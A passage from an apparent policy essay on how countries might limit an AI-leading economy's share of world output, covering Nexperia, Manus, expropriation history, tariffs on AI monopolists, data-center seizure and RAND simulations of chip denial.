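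Nexperia has in effect split. Its European head office stopped sending silicon wafers to Dongguan, and the Chinese unit, which now answers to Wingtech, found other suppliers. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that Nexperia is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines to replace the Chinese plant. According to Wingtech, the officials whom the Amsterdam court appointed proposed making the split permanent, with outside investors taking control of everything except the Chinese companies. Wingtech called this expropriation. The officials deny this and say they are not currently preparing to divide the company. On November 11, 2026, the court allowed them to look for investors and ordered Wingtech not to interfere or face fines of up to €300 million.

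Britain had less trouble with a chip plant in Wales that Nexperia bought in 2021. The government ordered a sale under its new screening law in 2022, and an American company took over the plant in 2024. The whole plant was in Britain, so China could not withhold any part of it. The Dutch government, by contrast, could control Nexperia's head office in Nijmegen but could not make the factory in Dongguan ship chips. Similarly, a government that seized a factory that ran on the leader's AI probably could not make the leader keep supplying the AI.

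### Manus

China had to undo Meta's purchase of Butterfly Effect, a start-up that had already left the country. Butterfly Effect, which makes the AI agent Manus, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan until the summer of 2025, when it moved to Singapore and laid off staff in China (*Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026)). It also stopped serving Chinese users. Meta announced the purchase, worth about $2 billion, in December 2025.

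In January 2026, Chinese regulators began examining Meta's $2 billion purchase of the AI startup Manus for breaches of export control and technology transfer laws, according to Small (2026), *Meta Thought It Had a $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus*. In March they barred two of the founders from leaving China. On April 27, China ordered the purchase canceled, after the deal had closed and Meta had started building Manus's technology into its products. A person quoted in the *Financial Times* thought the order was mainly a warning to others, because a completed deal is hard to undo (The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*).

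Meta complied within months. By June it had cut Manus off from its data systems (Stan's *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (2026)). In August the Chinese technology company Tencent and other former shareholders bought Manus back (Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026)). The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) had put the planned price at $2 billion, the same as Meta's purchase price. Manus resumed independent operations on September 1 and then raised more than $500 million in a round led by two investment firms with close ties to China. Bloomberg had reported that the round might value Manus at $4 billion (UA.News' *Manus raises over $500 million after Meta deal was scrapped*).

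China had no authority over a Singaporean company as such, but it had power over the founders and influence over Meta. Meta earned about $18 billion in 2024 from advertisers based in China, nine times the price of Manus. A government without similar influence over the buyer or the founders might have issued the same order without effect.

The income that China prevented from going to American owners is negligible today, but it could become large, as the returns on Naspers's cheap early stake in Tencent did. A screening system that stops very few deals could therefore still matter a lot if it stopped the right one, but officials would have to recognize that deal while the company was small. It is also unclear how much of Manus's technology and know-how Meta kept.

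### What screening misses

CFIUS reviews purchases of existing American businesses. A foreign company that builds a new factory or data center usually falls outside its powers, unless the land is close to a sensitive site. In Europe, national law largely determines whether a government reviews new plants. This is a large gap for AI, because UNCTAD estimates that data centers made up more than a fifth of the value of new foreign projects announced worldwide in 2025. An AI leader that expanded abroad by building, like the company in the German example at the start, might never need to buy an existing business. In March 2026 the European Commission proposed an Industrial Accelerator Act that would attach conditions to some large foreign investments in strategic industries, but it is not yet law.

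Foreign companies can also grow by reinvesting the profits of subsidiaries they already own, usually without a new review. Small purchases of shares on the stock market generally avoid review too, although together they can give foreigners a large part of a country's corporate profits.

The leader can earn income from licensing without owning anything in the countries that pay. An early version of the 2018 American law would have let CFIUS review some deals in which American companies shared technology with foreign partners abroad. Large American companies objected, and Congress left such deals to export controls. Investment screening applies even less to cloud services. When a Kenyan bank pays a monthly fee for an American AI model, money leaves Kenya but no Kenyan property changes hands, so only a tax, a tariff or a ban would affect the transaction.

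A company can also hire a start-up's staff instead of buying the start-up. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the employees of Inflection, an American AI company, and paid it about $650 million, mostly to license its models. Inflection remained a separate company, but Britain's competition authority decided that it could treat the arrangement as a merger, which it then cleared. Meta might have tried something similar with Manus, but the exit ban on the founders would have made that difficult. Few democracies could legally stop an engineer from taking a job abroad.

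## Which defenses held, and when force followed

Investment screening has provoked almost no retaliation, while Britain fought two wars over China's trade rules. The table compares the leader's response in each case with its losses from the defense. The loss estimates are rough and do not all measure the same thing.

| Defense | What it blocked | Leader's response | Did it last? | Effect on the leader |
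|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's trade rules and opium ban, to 1842 | Trade outside Canton, and opium | Two wars | No | Winning the wars added perhaps 0.1 points to Britain's share of world output |
| Mexico's oil seizure, 1938 | Foreign ownership | Boycott, pressure on silver | Yes | Negligible |
| Iran's oil seizure, 1951 | Foreign ownership | Boycott, then a coup | Partly | American companies gained 40% of the new consortium |
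| Oil nationalizations, 1970s | Foreign ownership | Talk of force, but only over an embargo | Yes | Ownership about 0.1% of American income, higher prices about 1.2% of output |
| Venezuela's Orinoco takeovers, 2007 | Majority foreign ownership | Arbitration, later sanctions and an attack, mostly for other reasons | Until 2026 | At most 0.02% of American income |
| Japan's investment and computer controls, 1950–1976 | Foreign ownership, some imports | Trade pressure | Until Japanese makers could compete | About 0.25% of American income |
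| Brazil's reserved computer market, 1977–1992 | Foreign microcomputers | Tariffs announced but never collected | Until Brazil dropped it | Negligible |
| China's joint-venture rules | Entry without sharing technology | Tariffs from 2018 | Partly | About 0.5% of American consumption, in one model |
| Digital services taxes, since 2019 | A slice of revenue | Tariff threats | In Europe, but not in Canada or India | About 0.01% of American income |
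| Investment screening, since 2018 | A few purchases | Almost none | Yes | Close to zero so far |

The leader's response depended little on how much it lost. Higher oil prices cost the United States more than any other item in the table, but it sent no troops. Britain fought over China's trade rules, though they had almost no effect on its share of world output.

Japan and Brazil opened their computer markets mainly because they no longer wanted the protection, not because of American pressure. Many of the defenses that lasted also gave the dominant economy's companies a reason to cooperate. The Gulf states sold oil to the companies whose wells they had taken, Japan paid IBM royalties, and France taxes Google without shutting it out. Mexico, which had a growing home market, was an exception.

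### How often governments expropriated

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often expropriation happens or how it usually ends. Stephen Kobrin compiled the standard count of expropriations in developing countries from 1960 to 1979. He counted "acts", each of which was the forced sale or seizure of any number of firms in one industry, in one country and in one year. Kennedy (1992) explains in *Relations between transnational corporations and Governments of host countries* that firms are not comparable units. For example, a large copper company in Chile can't be equated with 233 tea estates in Sri Lanka. The count therefore measures how often governments took property, but not how much it was worth.

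Kobrin counted fewer than ten acts of expropriation a year in the early 1960s, 83 at the peak in 1975, and 17 in 1979. Michael Minor extended the count to 1992 in *The Demise of Expropriation as an Instrument of LDC Policy 1980-1992* (LDC stands for less developed country) and found that the number fell to a handful a year and then almost none.

*Expropriation of foreign direct investments* (Hajzler 2012) covers 1993 to 2006. Expropriations rose again from the mid-1990s but stayed far below their 1970s level. They were concentrated in mining and oil, and their timing followed mineral prices. In the countries that expropriated, natural resources made up a larger share of foreign investment than elsewhere, but not a larger share of production. Foreigners had therefore put a larger share of their investment into the riskiest industries in the countries most likely to expropriate, which Hajzler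 finds puzzling.

These counts stop in 2006, so they exclude Venezuela's Orinoco takeovers, Argentina's seizure of 51% of the oil company YPF from Spain's Repsol in 2012, and Russia's takeover of the local businesses of Danone and Carlsberg in 2023.

A few governments did most of the expropriating. Kennedy, whose total is somewhat higher than Kobrin's and Minor's, attributes 374 of 598 acts of expropriation between 1960 and 1985 to 28 of the more than 300 regimes that held power in 79 countries. Each of the 28 took foreign property in every major part of the economy. Nineteen came to power through a coup, a revolution or a violent struggle for independence. Seven others won elections or led popular anti-colonial movements, and two, in Morocco and in Trinidad and Tobago, were responding to pressure from radicals. Only one of the 28, Salvador Allende's government in Chile, was popularly elected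 in a country without a recent colonial past. Kennedy thinks the main cause was resentment of dependence on foreigners, especially where they owned a strategic industry such as oil or copper.

### Why the expropriations declined

Kobrin offered four reasons for the decline:

- Governments had already taken most of the mines and oilfields by 1976.
- Memories of colonial rule were fading.
- Officials had become better at taxing and regulating foreign companies, so they had less need to own them.
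- Expensive oil and growing debts left countries needing foreign money.

Minor added that many countries had passed laws protecting foreign investors and were selling state companies, so they were unlikely to start buying or seizing private ones.

Kennedy accepted most of this but disputed the reason about debt. He argued that needing foreign lenders makes a country more dependent on foreigners, and that such dependence had provoked the mass expropriations. He thought debt might delay a reaction and make it worse when it came. The statistical evidence mostly supports Kobrin, at least in the short run, because governments between 1971 and 2006 expropriated less during financial crises. Iran fits Kobrin's third reason badly, because it was unusually good at regulating foreign companies and its revolutionaries still took them over in 1979 and 1980.

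Kennedy's long-run warning held up better. In 1992 he wrote that Argentina was running a serious risk by privatizing YPF, because renewed foreign control of a strategic industry could provoke another round of seizures. Argentina seized control of YPF twenty years later. Venezuela followed a similar course, opening its oil industry to foreign companies in the 1990s and taking over projects in 2007. Kennedy also advised the United States and foreign banks not to push Mexico to open its oil industry. Mexico let foreign companies compete for exploration and production contracts after a constitutional reform in 2013, but its next president stopped offering new ones.

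Forecasts in this field have a mixed record. The 1980 political science article *Sources of change in Third World regimes for foreign direct investment, 1968-1976* concluded that governments would keep asserting control over foreign investment. They did, but increasingly through taxes and regulation, and expropriation nearly stopped.

### Force on behalf of investors

In *The Empire Trap* (2013), a history of American intervention since 1893, Noel Maurer argues that investors drew presidents into foreign disputes a step at a time. The investors stood to gain a great deal and lobbied hard, while the cost to everyone else was small at first. Each intervention made the next harder to refuse. The United States took over customs collection in the Dominican Republic in 1905 and occupied Haiti from 1915 to 1934. Franklin Roosevelt gave up military intervention in Latin America, but after the Second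 World War his successors used aid cuts, trade sanctions and covert action for similar purposes.

Maurer finds that this pressure usually got the owners compensated. American companies that lost property through the 1970s almost always received its market value or more. The pressure did not make property safer, because the countries involved rarely changed the institutions that had allowed the seizures.

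An expropriation with full compensation is in effect a forced sale. The host country gains control of the asset, but the owner can invest the payment elsewhere, so the leading economy's share of world income barely changes. To reduce that share much, the host has to pay less than market value, which by Maurer's account the United States seldom accepted.

Maurer thinks presidents escaped the trap when investors gained the right to take foreign governments to arbitration, because that gave Washington a politically acceptable reason not to act. He warned that presidents could fall back into the trap if arbitration broke down. Venezuela's failure to pay most of the arbitration awards against it is the kind of breakdown he meant, although it probably did not cause the attack of 2026.

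### Force on behalf of lenders

There is a longer record of how creditor countries responded when governments stopped repaying foreign loans. In *Reputation and International Cooperation* (2007), Michael Tomz studied three centuries of lending to governments. According to Gersovitz's review of the book (2009), Tomz concluded that countries repaid because they wanted to borrow again, and that military and trade sanctions did little to sustain lending. The case most often cited against this view is the blockade of Venezuela by Britain, Germany and Italy in 1902–03. Tomz argues that they acted mainly because Venezuela's civil wars had harmed their citizens and property, and that unpaid bonds were a lesser concern.

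Mitchener and Weidenmier (2005), in *Supersanctions and Sovereign Debt Repayment*, reach a different conclusion after studying 43 defaults between 1870 and 1913. They find that 12 were followed by a "supersanction", which they define as military pressure or foreign control of a government's finances after a default. Private creditors seized assets such as railways in six other cases, and neither happened in the remaining 25.

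The supersanctions worked from the lenders' point of view. After one began, the extra interest lenders demanded fell by about 8 percentage points, and the chance of another default implied by bond prices fell by more than 60%. Foreign control of a country's finances lasted about 11 years on average.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, partly because most of Mitchener and Weidenmier's cases involved foreign officials collecting taxes, as in Egypt, Greece and Turkey, rather than warships. They also say that creditor governments applied supersanctions selectively, usually where the country had strategic or military importance, which is close to Tomz's point that governments rarely sent a fleet over unpaid debts alone. But Mitchener and Weidenmier have the better evidence that creditors benefited when a fleet was sent, whatever the reason.

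Some lenders also lent with no prospect of force, although they sometimes had other means of pressure. The Confederate government sold cotton bonds in England during the American Civil War and was still paying on them in March 1865, weeks before its capital fell. According to Weidenmier's *Gunboats, Reputation, and Sovereign Repayment* (2004), the government issued the bonds largely to settle debts with gun makers who had cut off its credit. He concludes that the threat of gunboats can explain only a small amount of lending.

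Creditors can now also sue governments that default. *Sovereign Defaults in Court*, which covers four decades of defaults, finds that such lawsuits have become increasingly common. American and British judges can in effect cut a defaulting state off from foreign lenders, which makes warships less useful.

### Conditions for force

These studies and the cases suggest five conditions that might make force likely: the leader can win easily, it cannot buy elsewhere what it lost, no rival power protects the weaker state, the weaker state does not pay compensation, and courts and sanctions offer no alternative.

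| Case | Could the leader win easily? | Could it buy elsewhere? | Did a rival deter it? | Did the state pay? | Was there another way? | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1839 | Yes | No | No | No | No | War |
| Mexico, 1938 | Yes | Yes | Somewhat | Yes, by agreement | Yes | None |
| Iran, 1951 | Yes | Yes | From invading | No agreed terms | Tried, without a settlement | Coup |
| Gulf states, 1970s | Yes, but at the risk of losing the wells | No | Somewhat | Mostly | Yes, by contract | None |
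| Venezuela, 2007 | Yes | Yes | No | Rarely | Yes | Attack after 18 years |

China meets all five conditions and Mexico meets only one, so both cases fit well. The other cases show that some conditions matter more than others.

The dominant state had a large military advantage every time it used force, but it also had one in many disputes that stayed peaceful. Dependence on the weaker state's supplies is a poor predictor of force. Britain backed a coup in Iran even though it could replace Iranian oil, while the United States could not replace Arab oil in 1973 and did not use force. One reason is that a state with other suppliers can sustain a long boycott, which may weaken the target government enough for a coup to succeed. Without other suppliers, it has to worry that fighting will destroy the supply it needs.

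A rival power affected how countries intervened more than whether they did. In Iran, fear of the Soviet Union ruled out an invasion but not a coup. In Cuba, which never paid for the American property it seized in 1960, the United States organized a landing by Cuban exiles in 1961 but kept its own troops out.

Whether a country offered compensation did not reliably determine whether it was attacked. Egypt promised to pay the Suez Canal Company's shareholders the market price when it nationalized the canal in 1956, but Britain, France and Israel still attacked. The United States, by then the leading economy, used financial pressure to make Britain withdraw. Peru took property from Exxon's subsidiary in 1968 and did not settle with the United States until 1974, but Washington did not send troops.

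Courts and sanctions have probably made force rarer, as Maurer argues, but they did not prevent the attack on Venezuela in 2026.

Two other conditions fit the cases better. The first is a motive beyond the property, such as the Cold War in Iran and Cuba, or drugs and rivalry with China and Russia in Venezuela. Mitchener and Weidenmier's finding about strategic importance is consistent with this. Britain's war with China fits least well, because the motive was mostly trade. The second is a local government that will carry out the leader's terms, so that the leader does not have to occupy the country. Britain left the Qing in charge, the shah replaced Mossadegh, and Trump accepted Maduro's vice president. In the Gulf, American troops would have had to hold the oilfields themselves.

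### What the record cannot show

Hundreds of expropriations took place between 1960 and 1985, and very few led to open force by the owners' governments. Force therefore looks rarer than the famous cases suggest, but this count may understate the risk. Kennedy found that regimes that expropriated on a mass scale usually faced no major outside threat and had the support of their own army. Governments that expected an invasion or a coup may have left foreign property alone, which would keep them out of the data.

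A list of wars also misses cases where a threat was enough, such as the treaty Harris obtained from Japan in 1858 by warning of foreign fleets. Mitchener and Weidenmier count some threats, including repeated American ones in Central America, but nobody can count the times a finance minister dropped a tax because he expected retaliation.

The leaders in these cases also grew slowly by the standard of Davidson's scenario, and few of the defenses cost them as much as 1% of their income. No foreign government's decision put a large part of the leader's own income at risk, so the cases show only how leaders behaved when they could afford the loss.

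## How far the defenses would limit an AI leader's share

An AI leader might grow many times faster than Britain or the United States ever did, and might depend less on foreign sales and property. The simple calculations below show which defenses would matter then. Their growth rates and prices are illustrations, not forecasts.

### Production at home

Let L be the leader's output, R the output of all other countries, and gL and gR their yearly growth rates. If the rates stay constant, the leader will produce half of world output after

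ln(R/L) ÷ ln((1 + gL)/(1 + gR)) years,

where ln is the natural logarithm. The United States has about 25% of world output, so R/L is 3. Suppose a leader in that position grew by 30% a year, which Sytsma describes as the usual benchmark for explosive growth, while everyone else grew by 3%. It would reach half in 4.7 years.

| Case | Leader's growth | Others' growth | Years to half of world output |
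|---|---|---|---|
| No defenses | 30% | 3% | 4.7 |
| Closed trade costs the leader 10% of its output once | 30% | 3% | 5.2 |
| Leader's growth halves | 15% | 3% | 10 |
| Leader's growth falls to 5% | 5% | 3% | 57 |
| Others grow faster by using the leader's AI | 30% | 15% | 9 |
| Others almost keep pace | 30% | 25% | 28 |

Exports make up about 11% of American output. A one-time loss of 10% of output is therefore close to what the United States would suffer if every country refused its goods and services and the people and machines that made them stood idle. After such a loss, the leader would reach a majority of world output only about 0.45 years later, because its economy would keep growing at 30% a year from a slightly lower level.

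A defense would limit the leader's share much more if it slowed the leader's growth. Tariffs and bans might do that if the leader paid for its chips and robots with foreign revenue, or if its AI improved by learning from foreign customers. If the leader could fund its hardware and improve its AI at home, tariffs and bans would delay its growth by a few months.

A one-time loss could matter more if growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, as Davidson assumes in his Forethought essay. Suppose the leader produces 52 units and everyone else, trading as one bloc with the same technology, produces 48. If closing trade cut the leader's output by 10% and left the others' unchanged, the leader would produce 46.8 units, and the others would now be larger and grow faster. An embargo near the halfway point could therefore decide which side grows faster, but only if it hurt the leader more than the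 countries imposing it.

### Copying the leader's technology

The leader's share depends as much on other countries' growth as on its own. If they used the leader's AI and grew by 15% a year, the leader would take nine years to reach a 50% share. If they refused it and grew by 3% a year, the leader would reach 50% in about five years, even after losing all its exports. Shutting out the leader's AI would therefore speed up the outcome it was meant to prevent.

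Davidson thinks the most convincing objection to his own argument is that rivals could copy the leader's technology. He points out that the graph OpenAI published when it announced o1, a model that answers better when it spends more computing power on a question, was enough on its own to make such systems much easier to reproduce. Customers who buy access to a model can train their own models on its output. He also thinks it is unrealistic to stop other countries from obtaining a robot or a chip and taking it apart.

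To prevent copying, the leader's government would have to block sales that its own companies wanted to make, which would lower the country's output in the short run. Davidson doubts that the United States would do this to other democracies, since it would make everyone poorer and conflict with American values. He thinks such restrictions might happen if a small group seized power with the help of obedient AI, or if the United States and its allies extended their export controls on chips to outgrow authoritarian states.

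Copying may not help poor countries catch up, however. Trammell and Patel explain in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on inequality in a fully automated economy, that poor countries have grown faster than rich ones for about 75 years because imported machines and methods made their underused workers more productive. If machines did all the work, this advantage would disappear, and incomes per person would stay roughly proportional to the capital each country started with. Copying could then let all countries grow at the same rate, which would hold the leader at 25% of world output but not narrow the gap between rich and poor countries.

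The leader could also make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources that nobody owns. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and Davidson imagines a country with 90% of world output collecting much of the remaining solar energy in space before others caught up. Tariffs, screening and expropriation apply only within a country's own borders, so they would not work there.

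### A tariff on a foreign monopolist

A tariff can capture part of the profit of a foreign company that sells AI nobody else can match. Suppose demand in the importing country is P = 100 − Q, where P is the price and Q is the number of units sold, and each extra unit costs the company nothing to supply. The company earns the most by selling 50 units at a price of 50, for a profit of 2,500. Buyers who would have paid more than 50 save a combined 1,250, which economists call consumer surplus.

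Now suppose the government charges a tariff of t on each unit. The company's best response is to sell (100 − t)/2 units. The importing country gets a consumer surplus of (100 − t)²/8 and tariff revenue of t(100 − t)/2. Their sum is largest when t is 33.3.

| | No tax | Tariff of 33.3 per unit | Tax of 55.6% on revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price to buyers | 50 | 66.7 | 50 |
| Units sold | 50 | 33.3 | 50 |
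| Seller's profit | 2,500 | 1,111 | 1,111 |
| Consumer surplus | 1,250 | 556 | 1,250 |
| Government revenue | 0 | 1,111 | 1,389 |
| Importing country's total gain | 1,250 | 1,667 | 2,639 |

The company pays half of the tariff itself because passing on all of it would lose it too many sales. A tax on revenue, like the digital services taxes in Europe, works even better in this example. It takes the same share of revenue at every price, so the company's most profitable price stays the same. In practice, each AI answer costs money to compute, so the company would raise its price somewhat. Companies may also pass on a revenue tax anyway, as Google did with its surcharge in France.

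The tariff no longer benefits the importing country if several companies sell equally good AI. Competition would then push the price down to the cost of supply, which is zero here, and consumer surplus would be 5,000. The sellers would have no profit to tax, so a tariff of 33.3 would only make AI more expensive and reduce the country's total gain to 4,444. The country gains three times as much from competition as from the best tariff on a monopolist. A laggard might therefore gain more from keeping both American and Chinese suppliers in its market than from taxing either.

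The tariff also fails if the seller leaves. The importing country would then gain nothing, compared with 1,250 if it had charged no tariff. A company that sold only in that country would do better to stay and earn 1,111. But if it sold in ten such countries, it might expect the other nine to copy the first. It would earn 11,110 in total if it accepted the tariff in all ten, and 22,500 if it left the first market and that deterred the others.

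The leader's government might also stop sales of AI abroad. Davidson notes that a ban would cost American companies a lot of revenue and could send their customers to Chinese rivals. Washington has already restricted some sales, according to Anton Leicht's article in Asterisk. He writes that in April 2026 the American company Anthropic released its Mythos model only to a list of users in the United States, and that the government intervened when Anthropic wanted to expand the list. He says the administration later used export-control powers in a dispute with Anthropic, in effect cutting off worldwide access to its Fable 5 model.

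Even a successful tariff would do little to reduce the leader's share of world income. Suppose the leader earned 10% of its income from monopoly sales abroad and every importer charged the tariff that was best for itself. The leader's income would fall by 5.6%, and most of the lost income would go to the importing governments. If the leader grew 30% a year and the rest of the world grew 3%, the leader would reach half of world income about four months later than it would without the tariffs.

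The tariff would also reduce the use of AI by a third, which the calculation of the best rate does not include. If using the leader's AI raised other countries' growth from 3% to 15%, and the gain were proportional to use, cutting use by a third would reduce their growth to 11%. The leader would then reach half of world output in seven years instead of nine. A tariff that looks best for a single year could therefore be a mistake over a decade. A tax that did not discourage use would avoid this problem.

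### Foreign ownership

Davidson's figures suggest that an AI leader could not quickly buy half of the world's capital, but it might build new capital that multiplies. He considers a company that starts with $1 trillion of self-replicating machines. If they doubled every month, they would exceed the rest of the world's $400 trillion in capital in nine months. He doubts they would double that fast right after AGI and estimates a doubling time of about a year, in which case it would take about nine years.

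Reinvested profits could have a similar effect inside a single country. Suppose foreigners own 10% of its capital, earn 20% a year on it and reinvest everything, while locally owned capital grows by 5% a year. The foreign share would pass half after about 16.5 years. If the government took 75% of the foreign owners' returns, their capital would also grow by 5%, and their share would stay at 10%. If the government also invested the tax revenue in local companies, the foreign share would slowly fall.

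The tax needed to limit foreign capital's share rises with the return on capital. If foreign capital earned 100% a year, its share would pass half in less than three and a half years, and holding it at 10% would take a 95% tax. Rules against sending profits abroad, like Argentina's, could increase the share, because owners who cannot take their money out have more reason to buy other things in the country.

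Returns might not stay this high. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) explains that capital keeps growing only while its return covers wear and obsolescence and still leaves savers the 3% to 5% a year they want for waiting. Land, energy or valuable uses for new machines may eventually run short, and the return would then fall. Foreign owners who earned no more than local ones would stop gaining on them, even without a tax.

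Trammell and Patel think that capital would escape taxes more easily in an automated economy. They imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries. When one country raises its tax, the investor puts all new money into the other. If the return is 5% a year, the low-tax country takes around a decade to hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the other. If the return is 100%, it takes at most a year. Factories that need no skilled workers could also go almost anywhere, including international waters and eventually space.

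The 75% tax leaves foreign owners with 5% a year, which would satisfy Albrecht's savers if every country charged the same. If a neighboring country let them keep the full 20%, they would build there instead. The first country would have capped foreign ownership but lost the factories, and its share of world output would fall. If the capital went back to the leader, the leader's share of world output would rise.

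A tax on capital can also hurt the workers it is supposed to protect. Albrecht argues that as long as labor still matters, workers with less equipment produce less and earn lower wages. Taxes on land and minerals avoid this problem because owners cannot move the land or minerals, so a country could charge foreign data centers heavily for sites and energy. Such taxes cannot take more than the resources earn, though, which Trammell and Patel put at about 5% of world income.

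Governments could prevent capital flight by charging similar taxes. Trammell and Patel cite a 2010 American law that persuaded Switzerland to give up its banking secrecy by threatening foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from the United States if they failed to report American account holders. Tax havens are easy to pressure because their economies are small. But in an automated world, the country that attracted the most capital might soon outgrow the countries trying to pressure it.

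In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that a planet-wide tax on capital would be quite feasible if the main powers wanted it, since they already use capital controls and impose rules on weaker jurisdictions. He also doubts that today's property rights would survive superhuman AI, and if they didn't, any large foreign holding would be insecure. His argument works better for a tax that the leader supports than for a laggard's defense, because the leader would be one of the main powers and its companies would own much of the capital that the laggards wanted to tax.

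### What a seized data center is worth

An oilfield can produce for decades after a government seizes it, but AI chips lose their value quickly. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, lose about 30% of their value a year, compared with the usual 5% to 10% for other equipment. At 30% a year, they lose about half their value in two years and five sixths in five. Much of the loss comes from the release of better chips, so maintenance would not prevent it.

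A seized data center also depends on things outside the host country. The owner can encrypt or delete the AI model before the host takes control, and stop sending software updates, spare parts and engineers. The host might instead run a model that its developer has published, but Leicht thinks Chinese companies, which have published many of the best ones, are becoming less willing to publish new ones.

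Suppose a government seizes $10 billion worth of chips, needs a year to get them running and then gets half the normal use out of them. By then the chips would be worth $7 billion to their original owner, so the government would gain about $3.5 billion. The country would also lose new investment from companies that feared the same treatment.

The obsolescing bargain that helped oil states in the 1970s is weaker for data centers, because the owner has to keep replacing the chips and the host country would lose out if that investment stopped. A host government would have the most power just after a large delivery of chips, and that power would fade within a few years.

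The threat of seizure could be worth more to the host than the seizure itself, because the owner would lose all $10 billion of computing power even if the host could use little of it. Seizing many data centers might also slow the leader's growth, which losing foreign profits alone would not necessarily do. Leicht recommends that countries offer sites, power and funding for American data centers in exchange for access to the best AI. He argues that the United States would find such a deal hard to break because it would have to give up usable computing power it had already paid for. A leader that feared seizure could build at home instead, although Leicht points out that suitable sites and political support for more data centers are limited in the United States.

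### Withholding inputs

A shortage of chips or chip-making machines could slow the leader's growth directly. If it held growth at 5% instead of 30%, each year of shortage would postpone the leader's majority by about eleven months, and a five-year shortage would roughly double the time needed to reach it, from 4.7 years to 9.3. The delay depends almost entirely on how quickly the leader could replace what it used to buy.

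Davidson concedes that no country is self-sufficient and that the United States would have to rediscover everything ASML has learned before it could make advanced chips alone. He gives three replies:

- A sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third, which would still leave a leader with more than half of what remained.
- The leader could use the threat of a break to negotiate terms that avoided the loss and still let it outgrow the others.
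- It could separate from the others gradually, so that its output grew more slowly but never fell.

Davidson's first reply assumes that both sides lose the same share of their output. If the leader's output fell to a third and everyone else's only to a half, the leader would need more than 60% of world output beforehand to still produce more than everyone else combined. His claim that a few weeks of slower growth would matter little depends on how fast the leader's economy is growing when trade stops. An economy that doubled every week would recover from a threefold loss in eleven days, but one growing by 30% a year would need more than four years. The leader would probably need large numbers of chips to reach the faster rate, so an embargo would do the most damage if it were imposed early.

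Rebuilding an industry takes years, at least at today's speeds. Sytsma cites estimates that a chip factory takes 2.5 to 6.5 years to build and a data center 1.25 to 5.5 years. Those estimates are for companies that can buy the machines they need. A leader cut off from ASML would first have to learn to make its own lithography machines, although advanced AI might speed this up considerably.

An embargo on finished chips would work faster than one on chipmaking machines, because existing factories could keep producing for a while without new machines if they could get parts and repairs. A leader that got no new chips would lose half the value of its chip stock in two years. The Netherlands has never let ASML sell its most advanced machines to China, yet Chinese AI has stayed within months of the American frontier, partly because Chinese developers could still use American chips. A leader cut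 off from every supplier would have no such foreign source of chips.

Withholding minerals is probably a weaker defense. Gallium is a by-product of refining aluminum, and germanium comes partly from refining zinc, so a rich country could recover both elsewhere within a few years if it was willing to pay more. China suspended its 2024 ban on exporting them within a year, too soon to show how long replacing the supply would take.

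Leicht names ASML's machines, South Korea's memory chips and Taiwan's processors as the strongest positions. All three come from places that rely on American protection. They also need American technology. For example, the light source in ASML's advanced machines comes from its subsidiary in San Diego. If the United States leads, though, Davidson's most plausible route to dominance is a bloc of the United States and its allies, and the allies could prevent that by refusing to join.

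### Denial in RAND's simulations

Sytsma's model for RAND tests what a follower could achieve by holding back the leader's AI and hardware. It has two blocs, and in each of them AI can fully replace human labor. The model tracks the gaps between the blocs in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have to run it. After the leader's initial head start fades, the gaps change each year as follows:

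- Change in quality gap = λx × quality gap + β × usage gap
- Change in usage gap = ρ × quality gap + λz × usage gap, minus a penalty if usage runs ahead of hardware
- Change in hardware gap = λh × hardware gap + μ × income gap

Here β is how much AI improves through use, ρ is how strongly better AI encourages wider use, and μ is how much extra income goes into hardware. The λ terms are usually negative because the follower's imitation and investment shrink each gap. But λx can be positive, meaning that better AI helps the leader develop still better AI and the lead widens by itself. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion.

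The leader can pull away because its leads in AI quality and usage can widen each other. If hardware is plentiful, the gaps grow whenever β × ρ, which measures the strength of this feedback, is larger than λx × λz, the product of the rates at which the two gaps would shrink on their own. In one of Sytsma's examples, each gap would shrink by about 20% a year on its own, so λx × λz is 0.04. But β and ρ are both 0.9, so their product is 0.81 and the leader pulls far ahead. When hardware is scarce, a similar loop can run from higher income to more hardware, wider use and better AI.

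Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen parameter values, giving the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and letting investment respond quickly or slowly. The gaps tended to close in about 20% of runs, whatever the head start. In 2,024 runs, just over half, the leader's income per person reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. If the United States, with about 4% of the world's people, had 100 times the income per person of everyone else, it would have about 81% of world output. In the runs where the lead grew but stayed below a hundredfold, the leader was on average about 30% ahead after 20 years.

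The simulations are less informative about how likely extreme dominance is. Of the 2,024 extreme runs, 1,942 had a positive λx. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so more than 60% of all runs probably started with a self-reinforcing lead. A narrower range would have produced far fewer extreme outcomes.

Sytsma then reran the extreme cases with the follower acting once the leader's income per person reached five times its own. Under "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its supply chains and construction. Under "ecosystem containment", it uses standards, purchasing rules and limits on platforms to keep the leader's AI out of allied and third-country markets. The table shows the share of these runs in which the follower avoided a hundredfold gap by year 20.

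| Follower's policy | Strength | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Denial resembles withholding inputs, while containment resembles bans and "buy domestic" rules. Denial worked much better than containment in every case, though the results without an intelligence explosion rest on only about 80 runs. Where strong denial failed to prevent a hundredfold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 6.9 years without an intelligence explosion and 1.3 years with one.

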